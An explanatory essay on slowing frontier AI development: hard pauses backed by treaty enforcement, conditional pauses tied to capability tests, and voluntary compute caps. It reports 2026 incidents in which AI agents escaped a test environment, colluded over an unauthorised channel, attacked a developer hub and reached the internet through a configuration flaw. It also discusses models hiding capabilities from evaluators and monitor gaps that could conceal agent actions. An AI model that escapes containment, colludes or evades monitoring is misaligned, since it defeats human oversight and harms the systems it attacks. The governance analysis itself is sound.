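# Slowing AI Development Without Coercive Enforcement

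## What dangers come from enforcing an AI slowdown?

An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which the most capable AI systems improve. Most people who want one fear that companies will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them, and that such systems could take power from humanity or destroy it. But getting every company and every rival state to slow down also requires some way to enforce it, and the proposed methods include foreign inspectors, trade sanctions, sabotage and military strikes. An enforcement hazard is a risk of catastrophe that comes from those methods rather than from AI itself.

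A pause is a slowdown in which the most capable systems stop improving for a time. Commentators often confuse the two. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models (the most capable ones) until developers can credibly control how they behave. He did so after a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. The newspaper The Tribune headlined its comment *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, although he had asked for a slower pace.

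A hard pause binds everyone and is backed by inspection and by force or heavy sanctions. Softer measures rely on consent, incentives, technical limits or ordinary law. Both fit under what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it.

### Why control usually starts with chips

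A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights until the network performs well. Developers then run the finished model, which is called inference. A model's capability depends heavily on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity behind it, often measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). It also depends on the algorithms and on the fairly small number of people who know how to get the best out of both compute and algorithms.

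Chips are easier to control than people or algorithms. A training method can spread by paper, by email or in the head of an engineer who changes employer, but frontier training also takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, describe the supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used in them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. They judge that nobody could easily hide a data centre with 100,000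 chips of the H100 class (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick), and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Control over computing power weakens with time, because cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls one consequence the access effect: more actors can afford that level, so a regulator who wants to monitor all of them has more to track. Scher and colleagues, drawing on earlier estimates, put the efficiency gain from algorithms alone at a factor of three a year. A single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly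 two years of ordinary progress.

### A hard pause on paper

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty with commentary on each article. They think developers are not on course to keep control of artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction reason enough to halt development, possibly for decades. They would impose the halt now rather than wait for a dangerous capability to appear, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. The United States and China would lead and would both sit on an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would do the daily work.

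The core of the draft is a set of numerical limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an already trained model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with an advance report, approved techniques, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
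| Chip cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The top limit is below the amount of compute developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a successor on that scale unless the technical body granted an exception, as it might for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety tests.

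The 16-chip threshold is based on how much computation a cluster of that size can do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, so a hidden cluster just under the threshold could reach the monitored range quickly but the banned range only slowly. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after three years the same sixteen chips could match the two-year run in 27 days.

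For this reason the draft also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, training across scattered sites, and the design and fabrication of better AI chips. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers who used to work on these subjects, track where they work now, and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which seems a manageable number to monitor, but they also count tens of millions of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

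Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations and serial numbers, which it would renew every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. The draft provides for resident inspectors inside the facilities, along with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and possibly a remote off switch. Operators would have to shut down any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

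The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, an idea the drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The Council must approve each one by consensus, which as written would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own soil. The drafters expect both governments to gather their own intelligence alongside the inspections.

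A violator would face closer monitoring, a demand to give up hardware, and sanctions. It could also face what the draft calls Protective Actions: cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. States that never signed could face these actions too. The draft sets limits on them. Except in emergencies, states must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be proportionate and come with a public statement of its purpose. Nobody may annex territory, and the operation must end once the coalition verifies that the threat has gone. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this scheme does not exist, and that parts of it are open to authoritarian abuse.

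### How enforcement could go wrong

No state has enforced a pause on AI, so the case against enforcement rests on argument and historical analogy. Critics describe four main dangers.

Enforcing a slowdown could start a conflict on suspicion alone. The MIRI draft lets states keep their chips so that people can keep using today's models. A state that decides on a breakout, a secret advance in violation of its promise, would therefore already have chips. The others have a short response window, the time in which they can detect the breakout and answer it before they lose their position. That gives them a reason to strike early, on incomplete evidence. Two clauses increase this risk. One requires parties to presume that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, and the other gives each member state that has credible evidence the right to take Protective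 Actions. The target may be innocent, and it may have nuclear weapons. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) expects that strong domestic support for a pause would create a temptation to go to war with countries outside it. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, on being willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

Scher and colleagues answer that once chips are in known facilities, a state could disable them with little harm to bystanders, and that this prospect should deter cheating. That is a good point about declared sites, but it does not help much with a secret one, where the evidence would be thinnest and the pressure to act highest. They also acknowledge a tradeoff in letting states keep their chips. If states instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, so everyone else would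 have time to wait for better evidence. Letting states keep the chips leads to a faster and harsher response when someone seems to misuse them.

Enforcement would gradually require more surveillance if the compute needed for a dangerous model kept falling. Inspectors who began with large data centres would have to watch small clusters and eventually ordinary computers. To hold back algorithms, they would also have to police papers and conversations that free countries normally leave alone. A body that did this across borders would hold powers that no international regulator has today, and whoever controlled it could use them for other purposes. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026), who would rather rely on legal liability, estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, give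 or take a factor of three. He adds that no natural line divides AI from other software, and that agencies tend to extend their reach even when the technology doesn't change. He thinks such a regime would amount to a world government, since existing global regulators can scold or nudge nations but not compel them.

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) takes the argument furthest. Barnett starts from an estimate of the computation a human brain performs and thinks developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same amount as the ceiling in the MIRI draft. That much compute cost on the order of $1 million when he wrote. If he is right, compute limits alone would not prevent human-level AI forever, and the research ban would have to stop developers from learning how to build it under the ceiling. He concludes that sustaining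 a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he acknowledges that this is uncertain.

The seriousness of this danger depends largely on whether a research ban can hold. If it does, the 16-chip threshold can stay roughly where it is, and most people will never deal with an inspector. If research continues despite the ban, enforcement will almost automatically widen in the way Hanson and Barnett describe. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a few researchers with commonly available hardware might be enough to develop a different approach to AI. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since states have mostly contained them without a world government. Hanson replies that the inputs for a bomb were far scarcer and have stayed scarce.

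Scher and colleagues also defend their treaty by arguing that the present course threatens liberty more. If a private company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This is a fair comparison between their treaty and an unrestrained race, but it has much less force against someone who proposes a milder slowdown.

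A temporary ban on AI development could become permanent. A government might stop development until somebody shows that it is safe to continue, which nobody could do because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. When the deadline passed, the government would extend the ban. Meanwhile, other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, would come to want the ban kept, and unused computing capacity would accumulate, so lifting the ban would look more dangerous each year. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. His best example is Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The government announced it for three months, but it became part of the phase-out of every plant in the country.

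Hanson goes further in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), saying he has never seen a committee with the power to withhold approval for a change later grant it. This is hard to reconcile with Barnett's survey, which counts the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) among those that ended quickly. The record is therefore mixed, and much depends on how demanding the conditions for lifting the restrictions are. Those in the MIRI draft are very demanding. They may include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. The draft also allows that leaders may want to see unemployment and the concentration of power addressed first, which is close to the accumulation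 of purposes Barnett warned about.

The remaining danger is that AI research moves elsewhere, which is a bigger problem under weak enforcement than strong. If only some countries pause, Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to move to laboratories abroad, or to stay at home and train models illegally on hardware rented overseas. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment while they could. People who care less about safety would then lead frontier research, and as they caught up, they would limit how long everyone else could stay paused. She also fears a sudden jump when the pause ends. The price-performance of chips doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a ten-year pause that didn't restrict hardware would end with systems 16 times faster ready for use.

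One reader of Belrose's essay called this a straw man because advocates mean a national pause as a stopgap on the way to international regulation. Another could not see the difference. The two camps disagree less about the underlying facts than they seem to. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that an American–Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next contender caught up. They would extend the controls by denying chips to non-members, banning research into better chips and, if necessary, capping chip production. Each measure makes displacement less likely but requires more inspection and more pressure on states that would rather not join.

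Defenders of a pause can also answer the fears of tyranny and permanence by arguing that states would abandon the pause before they accepted either. Barnett's own premises support this reply. He thinks a country that broke ranks might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined, and a government that could gain so much seems unlikely to build a police state to stop itself. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting AI for an extremely long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable, and she considers the stakes of too much regulation tiny compared with those of too little.

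The reply has some force, particularly against the worry that the world could drift into a permanent ban. But it assumes that the people harmed by a pause keep the power to end it, and a surveillance state might take that power away. Abandoning a pause can also do harm. States that left the MIRI treaty because they distrusted each other would still have their chips, and could switch them from running old models to training new ones.

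### Coercion by degrees

Every slowdown has some sanction behind it. A company that breaks a public promise may lose the trust of its customers and staff, one that breaks a law may pay a fine, and a state that cheats on an understanding with a rival may prompt that rival to resume racing. These sanctions differ from a strike on a data centre in severity and in who gets hurt. Some critics think such mild measures would give up most of the safety that a full pause could provide. A fair comparison between designs depends mainly on four questions rather than on the label "voluntary" or "enforced".

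1. Who must comply? A rule for a handful of companies under one government needs courts. A rule for every state on earth needs an answer to the states that refuse.
2. What must someone be able to observe? Counting chips in a large data centre is much less intrusive than finding out what a researcher is working on, and a measure that starts with the former may drift towards the latter as compute gets cheaper.
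3. What happens to a violator? This includes who decides that a violation has occurred, on what evidence, and how much time they have.
4. What happens if the measure fails? A limit that erodes slowly leaves time to replace it. One that collapses overnight could leave the cautious behind, with everyone else's chips ready to run.

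## Can a pause wait until a model shows a dangerous capability?

A conditional pause is a commitment to stop development only when a model reaches a stated trigger, usually a capability that tests can detect. Until then, developers continue as before, and nobody has to inspect or threaten anyone for training a model. The idea appeals to people who fear both advanced AI and the enforcement of a hard pause. But it works only if someone notices the danger in time and developers keep their promise when they would gain most from breaking it.

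### From a test to a stop

Suppose the worry is autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. A conditional pause would then take six steps:

1. Choose the capability, here autonomous replication.
2. Write a test. Evaluators break the capability into smaller tasks and score the model on each.
3. Fix the trigger before anyone knows the result. It might be success on 80 per cent of the tasks with 80 per cent reliability.
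4. Stop when a model reaches the trigger. The commitment has to state whether this covers training, release, use inside the company, or all of them.
5. Add safeguards, such as tighter security or further training that removes the behaviour.
6. Resume once the developer has shown that the danger will not arise.

A trigger of this kind is a capability threshold, meaning a defined level of ability at which a duty begins.

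In 2023 an open letter called for a moratorium on the most powerful models, but some people who took the danger seriously argued for a conditional pause instead. They expected it to be less of a burden, since no developer would have to give up something it was already doing. They also expected more people to support it, because almost anyone can agree not to build a very dangerous system. People would then only have to agree on which systems are that dangerous, and the more closely the trigger tracks real harm, the fewer people will object to it.

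They also cared about how researchers would use the delay. Much alignment research consists of experiments on models, so a month of research is more useful when the available models resemble the dangerous ones. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers studying GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A later pause might also last longer, because more people would support it once the evidence of danger was clearer. A fixed compute limit looked worse on this view, because governments would have to keep lowering it until somebody defied it.

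Supporters of a conditional pause conceded that a simple ban is easier to explain and harder to game. Developers might also stop too late under a conditional pause, but the trigger can include a wide margin, such as requiring them to stop once a model completes a handful of the replication tasks. A wide margin helps, but it also reduces the original advantage over a ban, because a trigger that today's models nearly meet would require almost the same sacrifice from companies.

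### Stopping together

A developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a rival with a similar model. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that all frontier developers stop whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Developers test their models, and if a model shows such a capability, its developer stops work on it. The others learn of the result and stop work on similar models. Work resumes only after an investigation and once the model meets a safety threshold.

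Participating developers would halt current training runs, delay planned ones, hold back the release of similar models, restrict access to those already in use and publish no related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are public, so participants could not release frontier models openly. The developer whose model failed would isolate it, guard it against theft and find out why it failed. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the bar for resuming higher than the bar for stopping, with harder and more varied tests.

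They leave two difficult questions open: how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and how similar another model must be for its developer to pause too. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but those experts could still disagree about which capabilities qualify.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers:

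| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who lets work resume | What a violator risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer | Bad publicity |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers | The developers together | Contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor shared by all | The auditor | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract |
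| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | Fines |

Voluntary pausing is the least coercive option, but Alaga and Schuett favor it least. Public attention fades, developers can choose tests that their models will pass, and one company that refuses to take part may be enough to cause severe harm. Contracts add financial pressure, but a developer with a very profitable model could pay the penalty instead of pausing, so they would tie penalties to revenue. They also suggest that cloud companies could refuse to supply computing power during a pause.

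Alaga and Schuett consider a mutual auditor the best compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. A single auditor would apply the same tests to every developer and would have less reason than a developer to overlook a bad result. But developers might lose billions of dollars on its judgement, and would probably accept that risk only if their main competitors did. Eventually, Alaga and Schuett want a legal requirement to pause, because it would secure the most compliance and let a democratic authority make the decision. Enforcing it would take only investigators, courts and fines, but a regulator would not have these powers over developers abroad.

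Competition law complicates the middle options. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act restrict agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to stop work could look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept a public benefit as a defence. They suggest that developers commit separately, without discussing their commitments, and that an auditor relay test results so that rivals don't have to talk to each other. A law would make cooperation easier in this respect, because companies that each obey a regulator don't need an agreement among themselves.

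Participants could also abuse the trigger. A leading company might report a danger to halt its rivals' work, and a trailing one might do so to catch up. Open test methods and protection for whistleblowers would make such abuse riskier. Alaga and Schuett worried less about China. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce there, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese firms from building frontier language models. The last expectation has held up poorly, since the Chinese firm DeepSeek went on to build DeepSeek-V3.

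### Moving the work elsewhere

When a model crosses a capability threshold, developers could redirect their work instead of stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support developing tools for pacing automated AI research internationally. They worried that AI systems would soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, faster than people could check the results. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded in August by proposing what this pacing might involve.

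IFP proposes that experts identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, incentives would steer its compute and staff away from that research and toward serving customers, building new applications, making AI research safer, or helping society withstand its effects, for example through better cybersecurity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Department of Commerce, would write guidelines in advance, including how much human oversight is required and how to keep the companies commercially viable.

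This is a very light measure. IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines yet, and does not think research is automated enough today to justify using them. Crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of a shift in resources, and progress might still be much faster than it is today. Companies would have less reason to resist, because they would keep earning money from their chips. But they could also move those chips back to research quickly, so if one company did this secretly, the others would have little time to respond.

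The threshold would also be hard to measure. IFP found that Anthropic's tests showed faster progress after its Mythos models, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration as of August. By November there was stronger evidence of acceleration. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his own company's acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only to a lesser extent to automation. If the threshold were a doubling of the pace through automation, companies and regulators would probably already be arguing about whether anyone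 had crossed it.

### A treaty with a trigger

Domestic schemes leave foreign developers free to continue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) therefore proposes a conditional treaty that would include at least the United States and China. Developers would come under oversight if they trained a model with more than a certain amount of compute, and a pause would follow only if the model then looked too risky.

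AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would make that judgement. They would examine a model at intervals during training, with some access to its inner workings. The developer would have to convince them that the risks of misuse, malfunction and loss of control were acceptable, and an institute could demand evidence that these risks stayed under a numerical limit. If the institute remained unconvinced, the state would have to make the developer stop. Earlier proposals for agreements set the compute threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues leave the institutes to set and revise it.

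The MIRI draft prohibits crossing its top compute limit, whereas under this proposal crossing the limit only triggers an examination of the model, so the treaty would forbid much less. It would still need much of the same monitoring, including customs data, reports from cloud companies and on-site inspections. Each state would enforce the rules on its own territory. This avoids giving foreign governments a general licence to act, but it means a national institute would have to judge its own country's most valuable companies. China could see a lenient American verdict as an attempt to break out of the treaty, and the United States could suspect the same of China. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body carry out inspections to reduce this suspicion, and that trade and shared benefits give states a reason to join.

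### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic made the best-known promise of a conditional pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. It could do so because the pledge was voluntary, and no auditor, contract or regulator held the company to it. A developer that makes a voluntary pledge can change it before its models meet the conditions for a pause.

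OpenAI has paused development twice without any law forcing it to. The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

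This halt had elements of both kinds of trigger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a capability threshold in OpenAI's own rules for dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework. But most of the repairs were to the containment that had failed in July, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In early September it began to release Astra with restrictions on the model's hacking abilities, so reaching the threshold changed the terms of release but did not lead to a lasting halt.

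OpenAI's September halt was a response to an incident, which at first seemed to be the behaviour of agents on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the pause on 26 September, a day after OpenAI had said it was reviewing several such cases from the summer. In one case, agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

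This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on about 20 September, so nearly half of it had passed before the public heard about it. The restart became public only on 23 October.

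OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company then fixed. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially use without its monitors noticing. But nobody outside the company had to approve the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also covers an earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The reviewers found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October.

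In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame cites. This is closer to a conditional pause, though OpenAI held back the model's release and not its training.

Anthropic delayed training for a different reason. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to meet a higher safety standard first, and would wait longer if it was dissatisfied in January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects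 continued and would recover some of the lost time.

These cases show that large AI companies will accept delays of weeks at their own expense. But none of the companies stopped training solely because a test result crossed a threshold it had set beforehand. OpenAI acted mainly after its systems had already escaped control, which a capability threshold should prevent. Scholefield and colleagues had foreseen that people might respond only to concrete harm, so they wanted companies to report incidents. An incident is persuasive evidence, but it comes late, and the next one may do more damage. In every case, the company also decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

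### Would the tests give enough warning?

A test can miss a dangerous ability because the evaluators didn't think to look for it or asked in the wrong way. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's score. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

A high score can also mislead, because a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help an untrained person make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal by the researcher Righetti for tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether novices with AI help could produce a bioweapon. But a convincing trial takes time, and a developer would have to decide whether to keep training while it ran.

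Developers also have a motive to train their models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett propose keeping the questions secret, varying them and involving human examiners. They also propose checking that the deployed model is the one auditors examined, since the version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined before its release differed from the one OpenAI deployed.

Secrecy helps less if the model recognises that it is being tested and conceals what it can do. Situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, is one of the dangerous capabilities evaluators look for, and it would also let a model spot a test. Evaluators can make their tests resemble ordinary work and compare the results with behaviour in real use, but they cannot be sure that this will expose a model that is better at hiding its capabilities than they are at finding them.

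An alternative is to reverse the burden of proof and let a developer continue only if it can show that its model is safe. This protects better against missing a dangerous capability, but it could lead to the indefinite pause that Barnett fears, in which no developer can ever prove that its model is safe.

Another option is to pause at a set level of general ability, so that evaluators don't have to foresee every danger. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a shared ceiling for capability until they could monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7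 equally likely options, and GPT-4's to a choice among about 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, or about two options, but says he doesn't know what they would be.

So the measure can show that a model is entering unfamiliar territory, but not whether it is dangerous there. It also has practical weaknesses, because companies use different data and later training can make a model much more capable without changing its score from the first stage. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

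MIRI argues for halting now because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. That also counts against waiting until a model shows a dangerous capability. Defenders of conditional pauses reply that developers don't have to predict capabilities, because they can train a model, test it, and stop before release. Testing at intervals during training would further shorten the time a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

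The July attack on Hugging Face weakens this reply, because it happened during an internal test of hacking ability, before any release. Alaga and Schuett had warned that some evaluations resemble gain-of-function research, because the tester tries to bring out the dangerous behaviour. If a model can escape during a test, pausing after the test is too late. Conditional pauses therefore depend on containment strong enough for the most dangerous model a developer might produce by accident. It is safer to trigger the pause well below the feared capability, and to secure the test environment before training the next model.

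### Stop now, or save the pause for later?

People who would wait often assume a pause can be used only once. They want to use it when models are most useful for safety research, and they fear that stopping when no danger is visible would discredit later pauses. Michael Dickens disagrees in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), which adds to Katja Grace's earlier case for stopping as soon as possible.

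The case for pausing early is that a pause takes time to arrange while models keep improving, so waiting until everyone is sure that current models are dangerous would mean starting very late. A first pause would also create institutions and experience that make the next one easier. It would show the public, which dislikes AI but believes nobody can stop it, that governments have a choice.

OpenAI's conduct lends this some support. Its second halt came within three months of the first, and it expects to "hit pause" again, so evidently one halt did not use up its willingness to make another. But short halts by a single company are weak evidence about whole countries. Covid restrictions gave governments plenty of practice, yet they also left some people more hostile to such measures. And a country that pauses alone is limited in how long it can pause by its lead over those that continue.

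Dickens focuses on what would change if the world waited for human-level AI, which he defines as AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such systems would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard against a stop. Models good enough to speed up safety research would also speed up other AI research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could then do the work of a team of specialists, inspectors would have far more trouble finding secret projects. Waiting could therefore lead to more surveillance later, which is a serious problem for anyone who prefers a conditional pause on the grounds that it needs less enforcement.

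Developers would also have to weigh a guaranteed loss against a possible catastrophe, and Dickens does not trust them to do it rationally. Anthropic's recent behaviour partly fits his worry. It went public on 19 November and still announced its training delay eleven days later. But when it introduced a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, it chose 14 days, although Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

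Dickens offers one argument against his own position. If AI starts to take people's jobs, public anger might create enough support for a pause to outweigh the financial incentives against it. Waiting would then be a bet that the anger comes before the dangerous capability. *We're not ready* takes a middle position, favoring a worldwide pause now but expressing much less certainty about a partial one. That uncertainty matters because a company or country acting alone can start only a partial pause.

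For governments, pausing now and pausing later may differ less than they seem to. Treaties take years to negotiate, and auditors need time to develop tests and gain access to models. Someone who wants a pause at a future threshold would therefore have to start this work at about the same time as someone who wants one immediately. Dickens adds that by the time the political support and rules exist for a pause "as soon as possible," AI may already be at human level.

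## Would companies keep a limit on compute that no government enforces?

Frontier AI companies have not yet tried to keep a voluntary limit on compute. Their pledges and joint statements of 2026 cover audits and safety standards, but none limits how much compute a company may use. A compute cap would limit the compute used in one training run or held by one organisation. It would be a firmer promise than the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, where each company chose its own dates and conditions for starting again. Outsiders would know in advance what a company had given up, and an auditor could check the company's records against the cap.

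### What a cap limits and what it leaves free

A cap on a training run limits the number of operations used to train one model. Companies can estimate that number before they start, so the rule is easy to state and to follow. The cap still leaves them free to buy as many chips as they like, to train many models just below the limit, and to let a finished model use more compute when it answers a question. A company could also stop a run at the limit and resume it later as a supposedly new project. The MIRI draft treaty tries to prevent this with a separate limit on further training of an existing model.

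A cap on an organisation limits all the chips it holds, or the number of operations they can perform per second. Every training run then draws on the same supply, so a company can't avoid the cap by splitting a run into smaller ones. But it could still speed up its research without buying more chips, by using fewer to serve customers. It could also rent chips from a cloud company or put them in a subsidiary, unless the agreement counted those too.

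A company could instead cap the share of its compute that it spends on making models more capable, for instance at 10 per cent. This would be easier to accept, because the other chips could keep earning money from customers. (A compute floor reserves a minimum share for customers or safety research.) But the amount of research compute would still grow with the company's total compute. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a company that cut its research share from 50 to 25 per cent would be back at its original amount of research compute after six months. It can also be unclear whether an AI agent that writes code for its own developer is doing research or routine engineering, and the developer would decide which to call it.

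### How a fixed cap weakens

Suppose companies agree today never to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run, about three times what DeepSeek-V3 took. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, after *t* years a run at the cap achieves what would take 10²⁵ × *gᵗ* FLOP with today's methods.

The value of *g* is uncertain. Scher and colleagues' factor of three reflects only better algorithms, while Hanson's tenfold yearly fall in costs also reflects cheaper chips. The table shows the effect of setting *g* to three, six and sixteen.

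| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10²⁵ FLOP run is worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Cap that would hold capability steady after two years | Time until a 10²⁵ run matches a 10²⁷ run today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²² | 1.7 years |

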